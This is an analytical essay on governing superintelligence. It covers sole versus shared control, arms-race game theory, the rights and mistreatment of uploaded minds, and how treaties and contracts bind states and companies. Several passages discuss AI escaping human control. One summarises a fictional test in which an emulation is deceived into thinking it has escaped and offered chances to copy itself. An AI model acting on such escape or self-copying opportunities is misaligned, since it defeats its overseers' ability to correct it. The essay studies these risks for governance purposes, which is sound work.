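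*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race for a decisive military advantage makes loss of control more likely. The winning AI would have to be able to defeat every army and every rival AI system, alone or in combination, and a system that powerful is very hard to restrain. States in a race would also move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap between open and closed models suggests that a lead may not give the controller much time anyway. These arguments don't apply to a controller who already has a long lead and didn't have to race for it, since that lead does give them time to work on safety.

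Defenders of sole control can also point to the danger of having many controllers. Bostrom and colleagues worry that superintelligence could lead to the discovery of a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and capable of destroying humanity. If ten groups could each build one, and each had an independent 2% chance of using it in a given year, there would be about an 18% chance each year that at least one would use it. Bostrom and colleagues say it might therefore be better to let one actor gain a decisive lead, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary.

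But governments can share control of one system without each building their own, just as two people can hold the keys to one bank vault. If ten governments had to approve each dangerous use of a single superintelligence, every extra government would make misuse harder. They would also decide more slowly, and in an emergency they might still be arguing when Marta would already have acted. Bostrom and colleagues want either rapid, decisive government or some way to slow AI development so that slower decision-making can keep up. A shared project would therefore need an agreed emergency procedure or a slower pace.

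A well-meaning controller may fear that giving up sole control would let a rival dictator take it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing to prevent this carries three dangers. The rival might win anyway. The race might cause a war, partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could believe they were stronger. And humanity might lose control of the AI altogether. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

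A controller's good intentions may not reassure rival states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which players act as governments and AI companies. In the game, strong efforts to make AI safe often failed because states that were behind started a war to avoid living under the leader's values. The organisers came to think that, where one AI system became dominant, an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to success. People may take more risks in a game than in office, so this is weak evidence about what governments would do, but it shows why Marta's promise might not satisfy Beijing or Washington.

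*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that states may have a selfish reason to stop, depending on how much they would lose if nobody could control the AI. For illustration, suppose two equally strong states each value winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, and a halt by both at 0. If at least one continues, there is a 10% chance that both lose control and suffer a cost, L, instead of winning or losing. The table shows the average result for one of the states.

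| What the two states do | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state continues | 80 | −10 |
| Both continue | −10 | −100 |
| Only the rival continues | −100 | −190 |

When L is 100, each state does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Once L passes 900, a state that expects its rival to halt should halt too. At an L of 1,000, for example, halting gives it 0 and continuing gives it −10. But a state that expects its rival to continue should still continue, since −100 is better than −190. So even governments that fear losing control of AI have a reason to race if they can't tell whether the other side has stopped. The argument about a worse rival is strongest here, and only reliable checks on the rival would remove it.

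Finally, even if Marta promised to hand over control once the danger had passed, she would be the one to decide when it had. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a dominant group might drift into permanent rule without choosing it. The group first secures its position for a few decades, then extends this to a few centuries as it grows surer of its own values. It may start for innocent reasons, since AI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would need extra stability just to stay safe during their own lifetimes.

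Marta has one good answer to this, which is to order her AI to hand over control on a fixed date and ignore any later order to the contrary. The same paper suggests a similar arrangement for groups, who could design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them and so make promises they couldn't later break. If outsiders could confirm that Marta's AI would obey the original order, her custody would be temporary. They would have to inspect the system, and she would have to give up her power to change it.

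### If nobody can control a superintelligence

Marta's AI has obeyed her so far, but Aguirre thinks no superintelligence would. He asks the reader to imagine being a chief executive whose staff get through a hundred days of work in each day the chief executive spends on a decision. A superintelligence would also do things its owner couldn't understand, and Aguirre compares the owner to a fern trying to control General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't tell whether the company was obeying.

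AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to help control the next. Aguirre objects with the fern analogy again. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it, the child writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the fern's fate depends on whether the chief executive happens to care about ferns.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, similarly writes in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* that superintelligent AI is accelerating beyond anyone's ability to control it. ControlAI says that we don't know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask who should share control of a superintelligence, because nobody would control it.

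The objection weakens the case for a sole controller at least as much. Amadori and colleagues, including Miotti, explain that people who expect the first builder to dominate the world assume that the builder will be able to keep the AI under control. Unless Marta can control her AI, her lead gives her no power to protect anyone. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, similarly argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, because every state would lose its sovereignty.

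If superintelligence were impossible to control, people would still have to decide whether to build it, and they could share that decision. The girl in Azerbaijan has as much at stake in it as Marta does. Control of weaker systems would matter too. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes only AI of roughly human level, so its warning would still apply if nobody built superintelligence. Aguirre says AGI might go well if people built it carefully, governed it by agreement among many stakeholders and stopped it from developing into superintelligence, but he doesn't think this is possible under present conditions.

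Aguirre's claim that control is impossible goes further than the evidence. He relies partly on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summarises as requiring a control system to have as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways of varying. But a passenger can direct a taxi without understanding the engine, because the passenger cares only about the destination. The passenger does need a willing driver, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that a superintelligence would be one. Aguirre says only that his conclusion "approaches" a mathematical fact, and he hopes that a very different, carefully built system might have provable safety properties.

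If someone found a way to control superintelligence, the problem of sole control would return. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the raw power superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escapes control. He thinks much AI safety research also speeds up progress towards catastrophic abilities. The statement Browne signed would lift the ban on superintelligence once scientists agreed it was safe and the public consented. A state that had supported the ban because it thought nobody could control the technology would then have a reason to want control for itself.

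## Control over uploaded minds

Even if Marta ruled everyone on Earth, she would have no direct way to read or change anyone's thoughts. She would have to find the journalist to punish her, and the journalist could keep her opinions to herself. Pettit's slave with the kind master could also think what he liked. Ana, the emulated woman on a company's computer, may not have even that freedom, because her memories are data that the company might learn to read or change.

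Sharing control may therefore do little for Ana. If ten governments have to agree before anyone edits her, she is still under the control of others, only now it's ten governments instead of one. She needs some control over herself that her hosts can't vote away.

### What a host can do

Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed many of the host's powers in a 2013 talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* He said that an emulation might have no privacy and that someone could copy, edit or erase it instantly. The reporter also proposed rights for emulations, including the right to refuse a shutdown and to decide whether to copy themselves.

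Most of these acts resemble something the law already forbids or protects, but the match is never exact:

| What the host does | Closest existing wrong or right | What is different for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses her | Unlawful detention, or sedation without consent | She feels nothing, but her friends are older when she wakes |
| Copies her | Identity theft; the right to decide whether to have children | The copy remembers owning the same house and marrying the same man |
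| Edits her | Forced medication or brainwashing | She may sincerely approve of the change afterwards |
| Changes her speed | Solitary confinement or exile | A short time outside can be a very long time for her, or the reverse |
| Deletes her | Killing | A backup may survive without her latest memories |
| Isolates her | False imprisonment | The host can surround her with a fake world, so she may not know |
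| Reads her mind | Unlawful surveillance | The host may see thoughts she has never expressed |

Sandberg asked whether an emulation should have "time-rate rights", such as a right to run at normal speed so that it can deal with people outside. If the host runs Ana at 100 times human speed and leaves her alone for a weekend, she experiences 200 days alone. If the host instead runs her at a hundredth of human speed, 100 days pass outside during each of her days, and she could lose a court case before she finishes reading the papers.

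Backups complicate deletion. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* describes Sandberg's idea of "partial deaths", which could happen when a host restores an emulation from an old copy. If the backup is a month old, Ana may have only lost a month of memories, as she might after a head injury, or the woman who lived through that month may have died. The law has never had to choose between these descriptions, or decide how many votes two copies of Ana should have.

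### When safety testing is the mistreatment

A host might do most of these things for good reasons. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a non-profit in 2080, OpenMind, that builds an emulation called Emma and wants to be sure she is safe before releasing her. Emma isn't an uploaded mind in the strict sense, because OpenMind builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. But she ends up with at least the mental abilities of a normal adult, and in the story there is strong scientific evidence that she is conscious.

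OpenMind tests Emma by making her falsely believe she has escaped into the real world, then giving her apparent opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, OpenMind erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has a forbidden thought, until she stops having it. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive them. Copies of Emma then go through about ten billion subjective years of further tests before the general release, which includes special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

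Bradley and Saad find ten kinds of wrong in this story: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Deception, brainwashing and destruction seem most important for Ana.

The deception is hard to avoid because OpenMind wants to know what Emma would do if she were free, and she may behave differently if she knows she is being tested. Brainwashing is just as central to the process. When Emma starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. Ana might already hold that belief when she arrives, along with other convictions formed over sixty years.

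OpenMind might justify the deletions as self-defence. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the deleted Emmas were too confused to threaten anyone, and that OpenMind itself created the danger by making her. It could keep backups instead of deleting her, but these would accumulate, and somebody would eventually have to run or destroy them.

Ana should need less testing than Emma, since she has a lifetime of ordinary behaviour behind her. But as software she could do things she never could before, such as making a thousand copies of herself, so her host would have some reason to be careful.

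Giving Emma a great deal of pleasure might not make up for the harm OpenMind does to her. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he couldn't justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. Pleasure for a later Emma also does nothing for an earlier Emma whom OpenMind has deleted.

OpenMind's other excuse is that a less ethical company would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, they will create the race they fear. They are right, but their answer leaves open what a company should do about a rival that won't stop. The company is in the same position as a government that can't tell whether its rival has halted. An agreement that bound all the companies would remove this excuse, which supports a binding agreement more than it supports trusting any one host.

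Bradley and Saad think developers should delay building systems like Emma until they know how to align them ethically, which may be possible for all the paper claims. They apply the same argument to near-term successors of today's language models, in case some turn out to have moral interests too.

### A thousand loyal copies

Someone with power *over* uploaded minds can also gain power *through* them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A government or company could create such a group as follows:

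1. Save an emulation when it is rested, skilled and loyal.
2. Put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software, to find out where their loyalties lie.
3. Run as many copies of the saved version as the work requires.
4. Delete each copy after a short time and replace it with a fresh one, before experience can change its values.

If 1,000 copies of an uploaded mind run at 100 times human speed, they do 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 person-years of work in a year, enough to replace a government department with 100,000 staff. A host could keep the work going for all 8,760 hours of the year by replacing tired copies with rested ones. Assuming a normal working year of 2,000 hours, this could more than quadruple the total.

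Someone planning a coup could find out whether emulated soldiers would obey by first giving the order to test copies. Shulman expects copies could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. A government could use the copies to uphold a liberal democratic constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

Most people wouldn't agree to this life, but the host needs only a few who would. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion after a day's work as no worse than forgetting the day. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk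 of death.

Competition would make people who let others delete them more common among emulations. Hosts would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of the computers, and then emulations who refused to let anyone delete them could no longer afford to exist. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it.

Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values requires significant sacrifices and that people overestimate how much cooperation depends on it. Organisms and small teams often share values closely, but nations don't. A group of short-lived copies of one person would be bad at innovation, since copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of shared values.

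Hanson's reply is convincing about a whole economy but less reassuring about an army. A ruler needs only enough loyal copies to deter resistance, and soldiers can be useful without inventing anything. Hanson himself expects copies with the same training to coordinate somewhat more easily.

Shulman also suggests that two governments that distrust each other could send joint teams of loyal copies to inspect both countries for treaty violations. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, and regular resets would stop them from passing on military secrets. But this would be an awkward way to enforce a treaty that protected uploaded persons, because it would routinely erase the inspectors.

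All these plans assume that the host can keep its computers secure. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing power, and more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves could easily take it. They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. That argument is somewhat weaker now because chips are much faster than they were in 2014.

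### The same scan under three hosts

Suppose Ana agreed to a brain scan before dying of an incurable disease, and her emulation has been running for two years. She tells her host that she wants to move to her sister's computer.

If the host is a medical trust set up to look after her, it has good reasons to agree. But it might decide that she is depressed, pause her while it considers what to do, and then treat her without asking. It might also want to use her for research. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that clinicians hope to use emulations to test neurological and psychiatric treatments quickly. The trust could try a treatment on twenty copies of Ana and reason that the original was unharmed.

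If Ana, an uploaded worker, asked to leave, her employer could keep her without having to argue. It could delete her and restore a copy saved last March, when she still liked the job. The restored Ana wouldn't remember asking to leave. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind makes Emma believe she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, because she does many office tasks best when she believes this.

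If the host is a state, it can refuse on security grounds and pass a law that makes the refusal legal. It could also start a second copy of Ana, question her about her sister and delete her, and the original wouldn't know about it and so couldn't tell a lawyer. But a state with independent courts could give Ana enforceable rights against the trust or the employer.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that several competing institutions would probably protect emulations better than one central institution. Ana's case partly supports this. If she can leave, her host has a reason to treat her well, at least as long as she can pay. But to move her, the old host has to send a copy to her sister's computer and then delete its own, and Ana has only the host's word that it did. If the host kept a copy, an inspector might never find it. And if the hosts' real customers are employers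 who want cheap labour, competition could make her treatment worse.

Under any of the three hosts, Ana's complaint can disappear along with her memory of making it. She would be safer if someone independent recorded when she ran and which saved version the host started, and if she could contact that person without the host's permission.

### What Ana can agree to before the scan

The host will probably say that Ana signed a contract. Mapping a brain in enough detail currently requires preserving it chemically after death and cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick. The woman who signed is therefore dead, and her upload, who remembers signing, has to live with the contract.

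If the uploaded Ana is the same person who signed the agreement, she made the promise herself, but she should still be able to change her mind, as people can when they withdraw from medical research or resign from jobs. If she is someone else, the original Ana had no more right to sign away the upload's freedom than a mother has to sign away her adult daughter's. Either way, the signature doesn't entitle the host to keep the upload against her will.

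Hanson is more favourable to agreements made in advance. He suggests that copies could accept the terms of their lives before they exist, for example that they start with certain resources and that their lives end when they can no longer pay. In his favour, a host might never start Ana if she could refuse to pay the cost. This supports letting her owe money, but death as the penalty for not paying would be much harder to defend, at least under a law that treated her as a person.

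The host could ask Ana again after she wakes up, which is better provided that it asks only once. Suppose she has a 10% chance of agreeing to work without pay, depending on her mood and how the host asks. If the host starts 20 copies, asks each in a slightly different way, and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The host can then keep a copy that agreed, delete the others, and present her as a volunteer.

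OpenMind could also edit Emma until she agrees. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft from a paper by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its designers give it a deep desire to dive into the sun, and it does so joyfully. Even if designing Sun Probe this way were acceptable, they say, OpenMind couldn't use the same defence, because Emma doesn't start out with the right desires. OpenMind has to put her through a long process to create them, and she can't have consented to the process that produced her consent. Nor can she give informed consent while OpenMind is deceiving her.

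Consent before the scan still has some uses. Ana can agree to the scan itself, say who may store it and under what conditions someone may start it, and name a person to contact when she wakes. She can also leave instructions in case the emulation goes badly wrong. Sandberg worries about emulations that have rights but whose existence isn't worth experiencing, or that can't express their wishes. In those cases, Ana's earlier instructions would be the best guide available, as they are for a patient in a coma. Once the emulation can speak for herself, her present wishes should count for more.

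### How far research has got

Nobody can host Ana yet. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by 2025 researchers had completely mapped the connections between neurons only in small animals, including a worm and the adult fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a human brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

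A map of connections doesn't show how the neurons behave. Researchers need recordings from a living brain to learn that, and no one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Most maps also omit the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammal brains to remain extremely difficult, so an emulation of Ana would probably require working out how her neurons behave from their structure alone, which nobody knows how to do yet.

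The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to check. The images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes) before compression.

Running an emulation would be expensive too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed the same, one emulation of Ana would fill the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 leading 2025 AI chips. Shulman's thousand workers would need millions of chips even at normal speed.

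AI will probably become transformative well before anyone can upload a person. This is a good reason to deal with control of AI first, but uploads still matter. Bradley and Saad point out that AI could automate much of the research on emulation and make it possible sooner. The people who controlled AI might then also decide what rights the first uploaded people had. It is easier to think fairly about those rights now, before anyone makes money from ignoring them.

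### If uploads feel nothing

Some people think that only a biological brain can be conscious. If they are right, deleting Ana would harm her no more than deleting a photograph of her. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and possibly reviving people, describes a narrower dispute about what an emulation must copy. One view is that each relevant part need only give the same outputs for the same inputs as in the brain. Another is that the parts must physically affect one another as neurons do, which might require specially designed chips. If the second view is correct, Ana could be conscious on one computer but not on another, so her host's choice of computer could determine whether she is conscious.

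The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he considers gradual uploading, in which artificial parts replace a person's brain a little at a time. If each part does exactly what the old one did, the person will keep behaving normally and saying she is conscious. It would be strange if her experience vanished when one particular part was replaced, or slowly faded without her noticing. This makes it plausible that she stays conscious, but doesn't prove it.

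Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable on present evidence to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1%. Even at 1%, ten billion years of testing would contain an expected 100 million years of life with such interests. People could also make the opposite mistake and give money and legal protection to programs that feel nothing, but that would be easier to reverse than deletion.

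Shulman's argument doesn't depend on consciousness at all. A police force of emulations that felt nothing could still arrest people.

### Whether to create digital minds at all

The simplest way to avoid mistreating digital minds is not to make any. According to Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003 that creating conscious software would be deeply unethical. He thought the first conscious machines could have serious mental defects and suffer from them, with nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

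A ban on this ground would have to cover animal emulations too, because researchers will probably emulate mice before humans. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat virtual animals. In his earlier talk, Sandberg suggested assuming that an emulation could have the same mental processes as the original, and giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. Metzinger's supporters could reply that nobody would know whether the painkillers worked.

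Bradley and Saad agree that avoiding such systems is the most obvious solution, but they doubt that it is realistic or will remain an option. A ban looks more practical for brain emulation than for AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. However, much of this work also helps ordinary neuroscience and medicine, so a ban would have to allow brain mapping but forbid running the resulting emulations.

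A permanent ban would also stop people like Ana, who was dying and might have preferred a risky chance of survival to none. A temporary ban on starting human emulations, until the law protects them, would be easier to justify. Even the Carboncopies Foundation, which supports emulation research, says in its *Ethics Framework* that people must settle an emulated mind's moral status, and who is responsible for its wellbeing, before the technology matures. Such a ban would have almost no downside today, because nobody can start a human emulation yet. It would be much harder to agree on once companies had scans ready to run and patients were waiting.

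## What makes an agreement binding, and who can be bound

A ban on starting human emulations would have to apply in many countries, because a host could otherwise move its computers abroad. A rule against sole control of a superintelligence would also have to cover many countries. Governments usually make such rules by treaty, a written agreement between states under international law.

Most of the law of treaties is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it. American officials still accept much of it as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law.

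Suppose a group of governments drafts a treaty that bars anyone from running a superintelligence without a joint council's approval. Marta already has a superintelligence, and her government is deciding whether to join.

### Joining a treaty, keeping it and leaving it

A government normally signs a treaty to show support, then becomes a party by ratifying it after whatever approval its own constitution requires. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. If Marta's government signed and then gave her a permanent licence to ignore the council, it would probably break this duty. It could escape the duty by announcing that it no longer meant to ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

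Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by unlawfully threatening or using force. If a government unlawfully threatened its neighbours with an automated army to make them accept its control of AI, the resulting treaty would therefore be void. The article doesn't mention economic pressure, so a treaty signed under the threat of losing access to AI chips would probably be valid.

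Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 requires each party to carry it out in good faith, and Article 27 stops a party from using its own law to excuse a breach. If the supreme court in Marta's country ruled that the council violated her property rights, her government would have to obey the ruling under domestic law but would still be in breach of the treaty.

Articles 34 to 38 of the Vienna Convention cover states that don't join a treaty. The general rule is that a treaty gives such a state duties or rights only if it consents. The state must accept a duty expressly and in writing, but its consent to a right can be presumed. Once it has accepted a duty, the parties generally can't change that duty without its consent. A treaty rule can also come to bind outside states as customary law, but this usually takes widespread practice, and a state that consistently objects while the rule is forming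 can stay exempt.

Marta could therefore move her company to a country outside the treaty, and that country would have no duty under it to stop her. This is a serious gap in an agreement among everyone affected, since a single host country could be enough for her.

Parties can leave a treaty in the way it allows, or at any time if all the parties agree (Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). Many arms treaties allow withdrawal at short notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, in which case a state must give at least twelve months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General's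 office replied that North Korea couldn't withdraw without every other party's consent.

The drafters of the council treaty could leave out an exit clause for the same reason. Some governments would then refuse to join, particularly while nobody knows what superintelligence can do. A long notice period might be a better compromise. A large training run can take as little as twelve days, so three months would allow several.

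Article 60 deals with serious breaches. If one party to a two-party treaty breaks an essential term, the other can suspend or end the treaty. If there are more parties, the others can do so if they all agree, and a state that is specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party can also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as secretly building a banned weapon might.

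For AI, this remedy could be worse than none. If one state secretly trained a superintelligence, the others would gain a legal right to train their own, and the race the treaty was supposed to prevent would begin. An AI treaty would need other responses to cheating.

Uploaded persons might have better protection. Under the last paragraph of Article 60, parties can't respond to another state's breach by suspending provisions that protect "the human person" in humanitarian treaties. If a rival state mistreated its uploads, Ana's government couldn't lawfully retaliate by deleting her, as long as a court accepted her as a human person. It would be safer to state in the treaty that uploads are human persons.

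A treaty can be clearly binding even if nobody has the authority to judge disputes about it. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A state that breaks a treaty is still obliged to end the breach and repair the damage, but it can dispute what the treaty means for years without facing a court.

### From treaty to domestic law

Ratification commits a state, but people and companies inside it mostly obey domestic law. In the Netherlands, some treaty provisions apply directly in court. In Britain, a treaty changes nobody's legal rights until Parliament passes an act to carry it out.

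The US President may ratify a treaty, in the constitutional sense of the term, only if two-thirds of the senators present approve. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and the 34 senators from the 17 least populous states represent about 7% of the population.

Even a treaty the Senate has approved may not change what American courts do. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of about fifty Mexican prisoners whom officials hadn't told of their right to contact a consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but that neither the treaties involved nor the President's instruction made it enforceable in Texas. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August.

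A President can avoid the two-thirds vote with an executive agreement, which needs either a simple majority in both houses of Congress or, on some subjects, no vote. Internationally, it binds the country as a treaty does. But a successor can easily abandon an agreement that a President made alone. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined it, and Trump left again.

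A President acting alone also can't create new crimes, and generally can't override an act of Congress. If the council treaty called for prison sentences for people like Marta, Congress would have to pass a law, whichever route the President chose. A later Congress could repeal that law, leaving the country in breach of a treaty its own courts no longer applied.

### Companies and individuals can't sign

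Marta can't become a party to the council treaty, because private individuals don't ordinarily have the power to make treaties. Neither do companies, trade unions or charities. The Vienna Convention applies to treaties between states, but its Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements with "other subjects of international law". The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) sets out similar rules for bodies such as the United Nations.

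After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's 1933 agreement with Iran was partly a treaty between the two governments. The Court decided that the agreement was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, and that it had no jurisdiction. Such contracts can still bind governments. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), an arbitrator applied international law to an oil contract and ordered Libya to honour it. But Libya had agreed to arbitration in the contract, and the decision did not make Texaco a party to a treaty.

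Individuals can have rights under treaties they never signed. Azerbaijan is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the village girl in Bostrom and colleagues' example could sue her own government in the European Court of Human Rights. She couldn't sue Marta there, or a government that hasn't joined the convention. Treaties can also make individuals criminally responsible, as the International Criminal Court's founding treaty does for genocide and war crimes.

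An agreement that gives rights and duties to companies, workers and civil society as well as states therefore needs more than an ordinary treaty. Governments and companies have found several ways to make such agreements.

### Laws that carry out a treaty

The simplest way to bind people and companies is for states to promise to legislate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), each party must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids. International inspectors also visit private chemical plants. A company has to obey whether or not it agrees with the treaty, so this method could also bind Marta, who might never sign away her power voluntarily.

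The company has no vote, and its duties depend on what the national legislature enacts. The American law that carries out the convention lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention itself contains no such exception. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI company would probably ask for a similar exception.

### Intelsat's paired agreements

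Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, gave companies a formal role alongside governments. Under its permanent structure, in force from 1973, states signed a treaty. Each state, or a telecommunications operator it chose, also signed a linked operating agreement and put money into the satellites. The United States chose Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962.

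Each government had one vote in an assembly that dealt with general policy. A board ran the business, and its members' votes depended on the investment shares of the operators they represented. Those shares depended on how much each operator used the system. Under the temporary arrangements of 1964, Comsat had begun with about 61% of the votes, so nothing important could pass without its support.

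The 1973 rules limited any one board member to 40% of the weighted vote. Important decisions could pass with two-thirds of that vote, but a member with 40% could prevent that majority because everyone else together had only 60%. The rules therefore also let a decision pass if all but three of the board members supported it, whatever their share of the vote. A large investor then needed at least three allies to stop a proposal.

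Later plans for a joint AI project have borrowed from Intelsat. Its voting rules are perhaps the most useful part, because an AI project would probably also begin with one country or company supplying most of the money and expertise. If votes followed investment, that investor could have sole control even though ownership was shared. Intelsat's main business was privatised in 2001, so shared ownership may not last even if the organisation succeeds.

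### Contracts to mine the seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), no state or company can own the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters. The rights to them belong to "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. A company that wants to explore must find a state to sponsor it and sign a contract with the Authority. The sponsor must then supervise the company.

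In 2011, the judges who hear seabed disputes said this supervision requires a sponsoring state to have suitable laws and take reasonable care to enforce them, but doesn't make it automatically liable for everything its contractor does. They held poorer states to the same standard as rich ones so that companies couldn't seek out lenient sponsors. AI governance could have the same problem if a small country offered to host Marta's data centres without checking how they were used.

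The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025, an American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied to the US government under a 1980 American law for permission to mine the international seabed without a contract from the Authority. Most states were parties to the convention by then, but a powerful state outside it could still offer a company another way to seek permission.

### Votes for employers and workers

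At the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, people from outside government vote on the text of treaties. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers. Each delegate votes independently, and a new labour treaty needs two-thirds of the votes.

If every delegate votes, governments have 50% of the votes, and employers and workers have 25% each. If all the governments support a proposal and all the employers oppose it, it passes if at least two-thirds of the workers' delegates support it, since 50% + (2/3 × 25%) is two-thirds of the total. Employers and workers can block a proposal that all the governments support if they vote together, but neither group can block it alone. If AI developers had a quarter of the votes in a similar body, they could argue against a safety rule but would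 need allies to defeat it.

But only states can ratify the resulting treaty. Employers' and workers' organisations have more than a consultative role, because they can complain when a government breaks a treaty it has ratified. The girl in the village probably belongs to no organisation, and people like her are harder to include because a government normally picks the delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations in its country.

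### The Bangladesh safety Accord

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. They agreed to pay for independent inspections, to make suppliers repair dangerous factories, and to stop buying from any supplier that refused.

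No state was a party, but the brands' promises were enforceable. A complaint went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union members and a chair from the ILO. Either side could then take it to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision under the New York Convention (1958), a treaty under which most countries recognise foreign arbitration awards.

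In 2016, two global union federations brought claims against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They said the brands hadn't pushed suppliers to repair factories on time or helped make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs.

The Accord shows that companies can accept legal duties to people they don't employ, but it didn't bind companies or governments that hadn't signed it. Walmart and Gap stayed out and helped set up a weaker scheme of their own. Bangladesh's government hadn't signed either, and a court there ordered the Accord's local office to close. A new body that included factory owners took over the office's work in 2020. A similar contract signed by AI companies wouldn't bind the governments that regulate them or buy their systems.

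| Arrangement | Who is bound | Under what law | Before which forum | With what exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
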